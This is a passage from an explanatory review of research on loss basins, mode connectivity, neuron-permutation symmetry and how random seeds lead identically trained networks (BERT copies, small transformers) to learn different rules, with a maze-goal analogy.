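In these experiments the copies receive different noise at every remaining step, so a barrier could come from one early difference or from thousands of later ones. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by training both copies on the same pictures in the same order, with the same alterations, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable results. Without any interference, the finished networks were identical. The researchers then changed one copy's weights once, at a chosen moment, and trained both copies to the end.

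The researchers measured the size of each perturbation relative to the network's initial weights, so a 1% perturbation is about 1% as large, overall, as those weights. Some perturbations pointed in the direction of one extra training step on a random batch, and others in a random direction. The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, and the researchers averaged their results over three runs.

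At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% in the direction of an extra step produced a large barrier. So did a tiny change to just one of the roughly one million weights in the version of ResNet-20 tested.

The same small perturbations had much less effect after 0.5% of training, which is 125 steps, or about a third of one pass through the data. Halfway through training, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the initial scale, still produced a barrier.

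This is consistent with Frankle and colleagues' finding that ResNet-20 became stable only after 2,000 steps, or about five passes through the data, because they gave their copies different noise throughout the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change. When Kwok and colleagues matched their perturbation to the size of one step's noise and compared the two methods directly, the single change produced smaller barriers, as expected. When a network settles into a basin therefore depends on the disturbance used to test it. A network may withstand a small change at a point when thousands of noisy steps can still move it to another basin.

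The direction of the change mattered little at the start, when both kinds of change produced high barriers, but it mattered later. A test that uses only ordinary training noise may therefore miss other kinds of change that still affect a partly trained network.

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, in which tiny errors grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, so the analogy describes training's sensitivity to small changes better than it describes how the copies diverge. Reordering the neurons didn't remove the barriers.

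### Design, settings and pretraining

Kwok and colleagues also looked for settings that make training less sensitive. The most effective change was to make the network shallower and wider, with 8 layers instead of 20 and a similar number of weights. It also helped to lengthen warm-up, the opening period in which the step size rises to its full value, from 2% to 20% of training. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, but copies perturbed at the start still ended with a barrier between them. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, made training more sensitive.

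The evidence on batch size is harder to use because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other. The main text reports that larger batches made training more stable, while the appendix reports higher barriers with larger batches. They also disagree about weight decay. Earlier experiments agree with the main text on batch size, and *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) likewise describes large batches and small learning rates as ways to counteract training noise. Larger batches should have this effect when the copies see different batches, since they average out more of the differences between examples. But this doesn't explain what should happen in the Butterfly Effect experiments, where both copies see the same batches.

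A network that starts from pretrained weights is usually much more stable than one that starts from random weights. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, copied it, perturbed one copy and fine-tuned both on CIFAR-10. They also ran the experiment with the datasets swapped. After full pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% left barriers of 0.01 or less between the two copies. When they stopped pretraining after only 0.24% of its length, the barriers were closer to those of a network trained from scratch.

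More pretraining didn't always help, though. The researchers fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model with public checkpoints, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the copies that started from the final checkpoint had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes made OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, less stable when fine-tuned on maths problems. Among four pretrained transformer image models, the one with an extra round of training before fine-tuning had the largest barriers, ten times those of the same model without the extra round.

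Kwok and colleagues speculate that a heavily pretrained model may fit its original data so closely that it becomes brittle when the task changes. Whatever the cause, long pretraining doesn't guarantee that a language model is settled in one basin when fine-tuning begins, even if it was settled under the pretraining task.

### The same starting weights, different basins

These experiments show that a network's initialization doesn't by itself determine which basin it ends up in. Frankle and colleagues trained copies with exactly the same initial weights, and the order of the data was enough to send them to different basins. If two runs with different seeds end up in different basins, the difference may come from the first few hundred batches instead of their initial weights.

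Frankle and colleagues also found evidence that a network acquires something in its early training steps that its initial weights lack. They trained ResNet-20, kept only the largest 17% of its final weights, reset those to their initial values and retrained the smaller network. It was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the full network. When they instead reset the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training, the smaller network became stable to noise and could match the full network's accuracy.

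Two runs with the same seed could still reach different basins unless engineers make the graphics processors add numbers in a fixed order. Adding them in varying order introduces noise much larger than the single-weight change in the Butterfly Effect experiments.

When the data order and everything else in a perfectly repeatable run are fixed, the initial weights determine the outcome, but predicting it from those weights can be hard. In the two-feature example, the boundary between outcomes was simple because whichever weight started larger won. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that the boundaries in real training can be fractal, with starting points that lead to different outcomes mixed together at every scale.

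Ly and Gong use an exponent, *φ*, to measure how sensitive the outcome of training is to its starting point. If two starting points differ by at most *ε*, the chance that they lead to different outcomes is proportional to *ε* to the power *φ*. With *φ* = 1, halving *ε* halves the chance. In a network of two neurons trained on eight data points, they found *φ* = 0.08, so halving the chance requires making *ε* about 6,000 times smaller.

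They also trained about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example was a 12-layer image classifier trained on handwritten digits with half the labels corrupted, and they recorded which neurons in its last hidden layer faded to zero. In one grid of starting points, they counted 1,772 different outcomes. The exponent was zero to within 0.002 as *ε* varied over ten orders of magnitude, so knowing the starting weights more precisely did not help predict the outcome. The result was the same on a processor with exactly repeatable arithmetic, and networks trained without corrupted labels behaved similarly.

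Ly and Gong could check the theoretical conditions for this kind of fractal only in the two-neuron network, at an unusually large step size. For the larger networks, they describe the pattern as consistent with the theory. They also distinguish between outcomes very finely. They found near-zero exponents when they compared what the networks compute as well as their weights, but two networks can differ in many small ways and still share a goal. For example, if every run produced a mouse that seeks corners, we could predict that goal even if we couldn't predict any of the weights.

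### Why runs stay where they are

Training runs tend to stay near one solution instead of wandering along the low-loss paths that connect many solutions, even though training noise keeps moving the weights. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab attribute this to the shape of the loss on either side of the path.

A ball jostled by random kicks in a ravine with a level floor spends more time near the ends of the ravine if the walls are steeper halfway along, because steeper walls leave it less room to move. If *g* is the steepness (strictly, the curvature) of the walls at some point along the ravine and *T* is the strength of the noise, the variance of the ball's sideways position is *T*/*g*. Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves the ball's room, and quadrupling it in 20 directions at once shrinks the room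 by a factor of about a million. Physicists call the resulting drift towards the ends an entropic force. It is proportional to *T*, so it vanishes without noise.

Di Carlo and colleagues found this shape on low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. The loss stayed nearly flat along each path, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They placed networks partway along a path and trained them, returning the weights to the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearest end, sometimes even though the loss there was slightly higher. They returned faster with smaller batches or a higher learning rate, both of which strengthen the noise.

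This is good evidence that the force exists, but the setup limits what the experiment can show about ordinary training. The networks drifted in other directions unless they were regularly returned to the path. The researchers acknowledge that the method for finding paths may also favour some kinds of path. However, they saw a similar rise in curvature on straight lines between copies of a partly trained network, and they had found those lines by a different method.

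As the researchers separated the copies later in training, the loss barrier between them disappeared first, while a bump in curvature remained even between copies that had shared considerably more of their training. A run thus seems to settle into a basin early and into a smaller part of that basin later, when curvature and noise matter more.

In the network with the two multipliers *u* and *v*, by contrast, noise removed most of the starting position's influence. The two results are compatible because in both cases noise pushes the weights towards places where its effects are weaker. This push keeps a run in such a place if it is already there, but if the place lies far along a connected curve, the run can end up in a position that no longer reflects where it started.

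In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) looked for a change in the loss that would mark when a run settles into one region. Yunis made several copies of each partly trained network, more than 300 in one case, finished training them separately, and tested random mixtures of the results. When the copies separated late enough, almost every mixture had a lower loss than the copies themselves. That point often came before the training loss had halved. The finished copies still differed substantially, with distances between them of the same order as the distance each had travelled in training.

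Mixtures like these would be expected if the run had entered a bowl-shaped region, so Yunis measured how bowl-shaped the loss was around the network throughout training. Neither of the two measures changed noticeably at the point of commitment. Yunis suggests that runs separate gradually rather than at a single fork. If so, someone watching one run may not be able to tell from the local shape of the loss that it has committed, even though spawned copies would show it.

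The weights gave a better clue. The table of weights between two layers can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. Yunis found that strong patterns grew faster than weak ones, as the larger weight did in the three-layer example, and that their directions settled well before training ended. Copies with no barrier between them shared their strongest patterns. Networks from separate starts didn't share a basin or those patterns, even when they saw the data in the same order. Yunis presents the shared patterns as a partial explanation of why copies stay connected, and leaves open why the low-loss region between them is so large.

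## Whether separate regions hold the same network with its neurons reordered

Two runs that end in different basins may have learned different things, or they may have learned the same thing with the neurons in a different order, like the original and swapped two-neuron networks. If reordering explained every case, early symmetry breaking would decide only which neuron does which job. It wouldn't affect the goal, because every seed would produce a mouse with the same one.

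*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that the number of possible orderings of the neurons in ResNet-50 has about 55,000 digits. Two runs that learned the same network would therefore almost never end up with the same ordering, so chance alone would put them in separate regions.

### The permutation conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that differences in neuron order account for nearly all barriers between ordinary training runs. They proposed that for networks above some width (the number of neurons per layer), training ends with high probability in a set of solutions where each member has a reordering that leaves almost no barrier between it and the others.

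The conjecture allows exceptions, so a barrier between two narrow networks or an occasional odd run doesn't refute it. It is a claim about loss and doesn't strictly imply that the networks compute the same function.

Entezari and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for wide networks with one hidden layer, but only at random initialization, before any training. Using more than 3,000 trained networks, they also compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. The two kinds of barrier were about the same size across many widths, depths and datasets, as the conjecture predicts.

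Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this result is also consistent with there being many different solutions, with barriers both between reordered copies of the same network and between networks that learned different things. A more direct test is to undo the reordering and check whether the barrier disappears.

### Matching neurons

Git Re-Basin does this by pairing each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other. For example, let network A be the original two-neuron network, and let network B be the result of a separate run on the same task:

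| Neuron | Weight in | Weight out | Activity at *x* = 2 | Activity at *x* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A, lower | −1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| B, upper | −1.25 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B, lower | 0.8 | 3.75 | 1.6 | 0 |

Both networks output 6 at *x* = 2 and 10 at *x* = −2. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs, so it pairs A's upper neuron with B's lower one, and A's lower with B's upper.

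Weight matching, which needs no data, scores a pair of neurons by multiplying their incoming weights, multiplying their outgoing weights and adding the results. Pairing upper with upper and lower with lower scores 10.75 + 17.95 = 28.7. The crossed pairing scores 12.05 + 21.25 = 33.3, so weight matching also swaps B's neurons. A higher score always means a shorter distance between the networks, and here the swap reduces that distance from 3.3 to 1.3.

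Before the swap, the network halfway between A and B outputs 0 and 1.75 instead of 6 and 10. After the swap, it outputs 6.075 and 10.125. The order of the neurons caused almost all of the barrier.

In a deeper network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers next to it, and no known fast method is guaranteed to find the best combination. The weight-matching algorithm improves the order of one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and stops after seconds to minutes, when no layer's order can be improved. A slower method, which worked best in the experiments, searches for the reordering that gives the halfway network the lowest loss.

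Ainsworth and colleagues completely removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. They did the same for ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but only after making the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%. The halfway network classified 51% of pictures correctly, compared with just over 1% under an earlier matching method.

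They also list known cases where matching fails, including narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks trained on handwritten digits, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings. Learning rates that were too high or too low could also make matching fail.

Early in training, a suitable reordering may exist that the search fails to find. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a parallel study by Benzing and colleagues, who found a reordering at the end of training, applied it to the initial weights and got a low barrier there too. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that one reordering can align two runs at every matching training step. The initial weights therefore seem to fix much of the relative order of the neurons, and the objection looks right to that extent.

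### Where the conjecture stands now

Since the conjecture (2021) and Git Re-Basin (2022), researchers have changed what they mean by "the same up to symmetry". Reordering neurons alone often leaves a loss barrier between transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, attribute this to symmetries that earlier methods ignored.

Each attention head has one of these symmetries. The head uses some of its weight matrices only in multiplied pairs, so doubling one matrix and halving its partner doesn't change the head's output. More general changes to one matrix also cancel out if the change to its partner undoes them.

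Another symmetry involves the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Transformers repeatedly rescale this list, commonly by an amount that depends only on its length as a vector. Rotating the list, for instance from (3, 4) to (5, 0), keeps that length at 5. If every layer's weights rotate to match, the network's outputs stay the same.

With these wider symmetries, Theus and colleagues found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained image transformers, and between separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Results improved further with "soft" reorderings, which blend neurons instead of swapping them one for one. But blending neurons can change what a network computes, so a low barrier found this way is weaker evidence that the original networks were equivalent.

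*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to much larger models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the current view that straight low-loss paths are usually absent between the raw weights but often appear once researchers account for symmetries.

There is still no general proof. Zhao and colleagues describe linear mode connectivity as largely a conjecture despite many experiments, and derive cases in which the loss barrier on a straight line between two solutions can be arbitrarily large. For one class of linear networks, they prove that the perfect solutions form separate pieces, four of them in a three-layer network, and that a suitable reordering puts any two solutions in the same piece, where a curved path connects them but a straight one may not. Zhan, Li and Wu found in *Analyzing the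 Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* that, for two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and falls again as the network gets wider, a pattern called "double descent".

The claim is weaker for pairs of networks than for whole collections. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* argues that the evidence mostly supports the weak version, in which any two networks can be aligned but each new pair may need a new reordering. If all runs shared one basin, a single reordering of each network should align it with all the others at once. *Model Merging* shows that pairwise matchings can conflict. Reordering a network to match a second, then a third, and then its original self left it in a different basin from its original one.

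### Copies with the same starting weights

The Butterfly Effect experiments test the objection differently, by starting both copies with the same neurons in the same order. If barriers came only from random initial orderings, there shouldn't be one between these copies. But a barrier appeared even when the only difference between them was a tiny change at the start of training.

The change might still have caused neurons to swap roles during training. Kwok and colleagues tested this by applying Git Re-Basin's matching to the trained copies, but it didn't lower the barriers. Matching tended to move more neurons in pairs with higher barriers, so some neurons may have swapped roles. Kwok and colleagues still think reordering is unlikely to explain the barriers, since matching usually lowers the barrier at least a little between networks with different starting weights.

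They don't claim to have ruled out a good reordering, because a failed search can't show that none exists. The search covers a tiny fraction of the possible reorderings, and it looks for the one with the smallest distance between the weights, which may not be the one with the lowest barrier. The result can also depend on the search's random seed. *Model Merging* reports that the accuracy of networks merged with Git Re-Basin varied by up to 10% across seeds.

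A barrier can remain even after a good matching, because averaging two networks can change the mean and spread of their internal signals. Resetting these often improves the halfway network considerably. Ainsworth and colleagues needed very wide versions of ResNet-20 to remove the barrier, so Kwok and colleagues' result on a smaller version doesn't refute a conjecture about sufficiently wide networks.

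Kwok and colleagues' other test doesn't require the search. They gave both copies the same pictures and measured the difference in activity in the last block of layers using angular CKA. This measure compares which pictures each network represents as similar to one another, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect it. An angle of 0 degrees means the patterns of similarity are the same, and 90 degrees means they have no resemblance. Making the change earlier or bigger increased the angle, which also rose with the barrier.

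The differences in internal activity seem to have produced different answers here, though they don't have to. Averaging the outputs of two copies generally gave higher accuracy when their activity was less similar. Averaging identical outputs can't improve accuracy, so these copies must have given different outputs on some pictures. The pattern didn't hold for image transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

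### Whether lucky seeds are better

Even if training runs compute different functions, the differences may be unimportant. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that much of the variation in test accuracy comes from the limited size of the test set.

Jordan trained ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half to check whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second.

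The explanation is that runs make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, about 22.0% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.8% did.

Independent errors alone can produce the observed spread. If every run classifies 9,000 of the pictures correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 1,000, average accuracy is 95%, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16 pictures, which is 0.16 percentage points. Jordan did this calculation with the real error rate for each picture and got 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would be about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, giving a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

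These results count against the strictest version of the reordering objection, in which all runs compute the same function, so each picture would be classified correctly by every run or by none. They support a weaker version, in which runs differ on hard pictures but no run is noticeably better overall.

That conclusion applies only to new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In mazes with the cheese always in the corner, accuracy would hardly vary between seeds, even if half the seeds had produced the wrong goal.

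Errors on distinguishing tests are also unlikely to be independent, since a mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner in one maze will probably do so in the next. Suppose half of all seeds produce each kind of mouse, and we test every mouse in 1,000 mazes where the cheese has moved. About half the mice would score near 100% and half near 0%, whereas with independent errors, success rates would cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Jordan found that the analysis does not hold when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, and that real differences between runs are large in that case. It also does not hold when training is unusually unstable, as in fine-tuning the larger version of the language model BERT.

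### What barriers can't tell us about goals

Two networks can behave identically even if no reordering removes the barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues built such a pair by hand. Each network takes two numbers and has to answer yes if the first is negative and the second positive, and the two networks give the same yes-or-no answer to every input. One checks the second number in its first hidden layer and the first number in the next layer, while the other does the reverse. With two layers of two neurons there are only four reorderings, and none removes the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that ordinary training avoids such pairs, but the example shows that a barrier doesn't prove a difference in behaviour, let alone in goals.

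Conversely, networks can behave differently with little or no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found some difference in internal activity even between copies with no barrier. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* reports that accuracy can drop by up to 15% between two networks with only a small barrier in loss. In another experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues, two networks were each trained mostly on a different half of the CIFAR-100 classes. After matching, a mixture of the two had a lower test loss than either.

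In the earlier example with two features, the three-layer network's two extreme forms can behave very differently, since one outputs *x* and the other outputs *y*. Each path can be treated as a chain of neurons in an ordinary network, with missing connections set to zero. On the training data, where *x* and *y* are both 1, the network halfway between the two forms outputs only 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25 instead of 1, so there is a barrier.

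Weight matching would reorder the second network so that *y* passes through the same neurons that carry *x* in the first. The two networks then differ only in which input feeds those neurons, and the network halfway between them outputs 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*, which is 1 on the training data. Every other mixture also outputs 1 there, so the barrier is exactly zero. But at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the first network still outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

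## Identically trained networks that follow different rules

To tell whether two networks have learned the same rule, researchers have to test them on cases where the possible rules disagree. Ordinary accuracy and loss barriers can't show this. Language researchers have often run such tests, because grammar has pairs of rules that agree on most sentences and conflict on a few. Their networks label or complete text, so "rule" is a more natural word than "goal" for what they learn. But the seed could determine which rule a network follows, just as it could determine whether an agent pursues the cheese or the corner.

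### A hundred copies of BERT

An early demonstration used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to classify sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

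On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set built to expose shortcuts that usually work on MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A network that relies on it will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

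| Pairs on which word overlap misleads | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Extra clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("the student was stopped by the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Independent errors, which explained most of the variation in Jordan's image classifiers, can't explain a spread this wide. Even with only 100 test pairs, independent errors around an average of 19% would give a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, but the measured standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

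The seed mattered only for some kinds of sentence, though. Every copy failed on passives and did badly on pairs targeting two other shortcuts, one based on runs of consecutive words and one on whole grammatical units. In those cases, BERT and its training data had effectively fixed the answer.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where each run ends up. They didn't examine the loss itself, and their averages don't show whether the copies followed a few distinct rules or differed only in degree.

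### Two basins on MNLI

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took up that question with the same 100 copies in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. This work is also old now, but it is still the most direct attempt to connect basins with rules. They compared the five copies that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Straight lines between copies in the same group had little or no barrier, while lines between copies in different groups often had a large one. They measured these barriers on ordinary MNLI pairs, where all the copies did about equally well.

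This was unexpected, because image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had usually ended in one basin.

To sort all 100 copies, the researchers defined a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The convexity gap between two networks is the largest barrier between any two points on the line joining them, whereas the ordinary barrier is measured only between the ends. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The ordinary barrier is zero, since the loss never rises above 0.5. But the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

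Grouping the copies by this gap gave one cluster of 88 and another of 12. On the word-overlap pairs, the larger cluster averaged 30% and the smaller one 10%. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the averages were 84.4% and 83.9%.

Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster aware of syntax and the smaller one unaware of it. The larger cluster's 30% is still well below chance. Its members also tended to do worse than the smaller cluster's on pairs such as "if the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "the artist slept", which mislead a network that treats any complete clause as implied. A network that ignores grammar is less likely to make that mistake. The networks in the two basins therefore seem to follow different shortcuts rather than the correct rule.

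*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping the copies by HANS score as essentially equivalent to grouping them by connectivity. The published averages and spreads support a weaker claim, that knowing a copy's cluster helps predict its behavior but copies in the same cluster still differ a good deal. By a standard calculation from those figures, cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in word-overlap scores. The rest is variation within clusters, mostly within the larger one.

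### Runs that stayed and runs that switched

Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other tasks. In the first, QQP, the network decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The diagnostic set contains questions with their words rearranged, which can change the meaning. The 100 fine-tuned copies again formed two clusters, but these differed only slightly on the diagnostic set, averaging 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed paraphrases and false alarms. Cluster membership matched ordinary performance at least as well as it matched diagnostic performance, and the researchers acknowledge that word order may not be what separates these clusters.

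The second task, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. One of the 48 copies accounted for all the large gaps. That copy also did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but a single copy is weak evidence.

For the QQP runs, the researchers measured the gaps at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it with more training, while copies in the poorer cluster but near the boundary tended to drift towards the better one. So more training did not bring every copy to the better rule, and how settled a copy was depended on its distance from the boundary.

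This does not establish that the runs committed to a rule. Juneja and colleagues followed each run once and did not train copies from its checkpoints, so they can't tell how much noise a central run could have withstood. The choice was also early only relative to fine-tuning, because BERT was already fully pretrained.

Reordered neurons probably don't explain the two clusters. When the researchers applied the matching methods from Git Re-Basin within each attention head, the best order they found was the existing one. That makes sense for copies of a single pretrained network. The search could still have missed a better order.

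However, whether seeds split into clusters can depend on fairly minor details of training. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, did much better on the word-overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters, even though its barriers were of similar size. Training the added classifier with BERT's own weights frozen, before fine-tuning the whole network, also removed most of the clustering in BERT.

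### When a barrier implies different mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tried to generalise the link between basins and behaviour. Their definition of two networks working in the same way is based on what each network ignores.

A picture can be treated as the product of separate attributes, such as the shape of an object and its background. An intervention changes only one attribute. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same when the attribute takes other values. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. For example, if every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, one network might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass. Both could label every training picture correctly, but they are mechanistically dissimilar because only the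 second fails when the grass becomes sand.

This is close to the idea of a distinguishing test. Moving the cheese is an intervention, and it doesn't change the behavior of a mouse that seeks corners. The definition depends on the list of interventions, though, so two networks could count as similar only because nobody thought of the intervention that would distinguish them.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two trained networks, "up to architectural symmetries", the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. The qualification is needed because the original and swapped two-neuron networks compute the same function despite the large barrier between them. A barrier is therefore evidence of dissimilar mechanisms only if it remains under every reordering of the neurons, and failing to find a reordering that removes it doesn't prove that none exists.

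The conjecture may need to be further restricted to networks that ordinary training finds, which are Lubana and colleagues' main concern. Ainsworth and colleagues built a pair of networks by hand that behave identically even though no reordering removes the barrier between them. Without the restriction, this pair looks like a counterexample.

The researchers prove the conjecture only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. Their other evidence comes from experiments. In one set, they added a small box to each CIFAR-10 photograph and placed it according to the correct class. A classifier trained on these pictures relied on the box, while one trained on the plain photographs ignored it. They found curved low-loss paths between the two classifiers but no straight ones, even after matching neurons. In another set, they took classifiers that relied on the box and fine-tuned them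 on plain photographs. Where a loss barrier separated the original network from the fine-tuned one, the two also responded differently when the box moved.

The classifiers in the first set were trained on different data, so that experiment doesn't test whether the random seed can make a network rely on the box rather than the object. It shows only what happens to the loss when two networks rely on different features.

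Lubana and colleagues recognise that the converse of the conjecture is false, because two networks can be linearly connected and still use different mechanisms. The two extreme forms of the earlier two-feature network are one example, though Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mainly theoretical. A barrier that survives a thorough search for reorderings is a reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but networks with no barrier between them may still behave differently.

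### Choosing between two rules of grammar

Experiments with small networks trained from scratch show more clearly how the random seed affects which rule a network learns, because researchers can make sure that the training data fit both rules exactly. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, which English does by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. A network could learn what the researchers call the linear rule, which moves the first such verb in the sentence, or the hierarchical rule, which is correct and moves the one that belongs to the main clause.

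The hierarchical rule forms a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. In every training question, these were the same verb. They differ for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". On test sentences like this one, a network scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule.

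The researchers trained 50 seeds on each mix of data. All of them were perfect on new questions of the kind used in training, but their accuracy on the distinguishing sentences varied widely. Some runs stabilized, while others kept swinging between high and low accuracy. The researchers measured this by averaging how much accuracy changed from one checkpoint to the next. For example, a run that went from 20% to 80% and back to 30% would have an average change of 55 points. In the five mixes used for this comparison, all the stable runs finished at about 0% or 100%. The unstable ones often finished in between, without having settled on either rule.

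The odds depended on a second task in the training data, in which the network repeated a statement. Some of these statements had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn sentence, but they did not show which verb to move in a question. Qin and colleagues varied how many statements had a clause in the middle and how many had one at the end.

| Statements to repeat | Result on distinguishing sentences |
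|---|---|
| All with the clause at the end | About 25%, so neither rule |
| 99% at the end, 1% in the middle | Linear rule on nearly every seed |
| 10% at the end, 90% in the middle | Stable runs split between the rules, and many runs unstable |
| All with the clause in the middle | Hierarchical rule on most seeds |

So data can favour one rule without contradicting the other on the task. This resembles the two-feature example, where strengthening one signal could outweigh the starting weights. The data largely determine the outcome near the ends of the range, and the seed has more influence in between.

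The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, networks that saw fewer than five different structures memorised, applying the rule only to structures they had already seen. Training was unstable with about 5 to 20 structures, but with 50 or more, nearly every run committed to a rule.

The timing counts against a simple account in which runs commit early. On the original version of the data, all the runs followed much the same course until the training loss levelled off. At that point they all scored 0% on the distinguishing sentences, so every seed had first learned the linear rule. The runs separated only afterwards, with some moving to the hierarchical rule and others wavering. Some hidden difference in the weights could have fixed each run's outcome earlier, and a spawning experiment could check for one. But someone who tested the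 networks as soon as they had mastered the training data would have wrongly concluded that they would all keep following the linear rule.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found similar groups on a different task. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A network could check whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or whether the brackets were properly nested. The two rules gave the same answer on every training string, but they give different answers on strings like "())(", which has two of each bracket but is not properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings where the rules disagree, most networks fell into one of two groups, one that counted brackets and one that checked nesting.

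The 270 networks differed in design and settings as well as in seed. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay made networks more consistent, but it favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer ones, so it doesn't simply push every network towards the same simpler rule.

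A third, smaller group classified unfamiliar strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. This shortcut would get half of the negative training examples wrong, so these networks can't have been using it on the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks picked it up early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. The researchers saw this behaviour only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, though some other networks passed through a similar stage. If the suppression explanation is right, something learned early can affect behaviour in new situations even though it no longer has any visible effect on the training task.

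### Learning a skill late, or never

A network may fail a test because it follows a different rule, or because it hasn't learned how to do the task. Either can split networks trained from different seeds into two groups, but only a difference in rules resembles a choice between goals.

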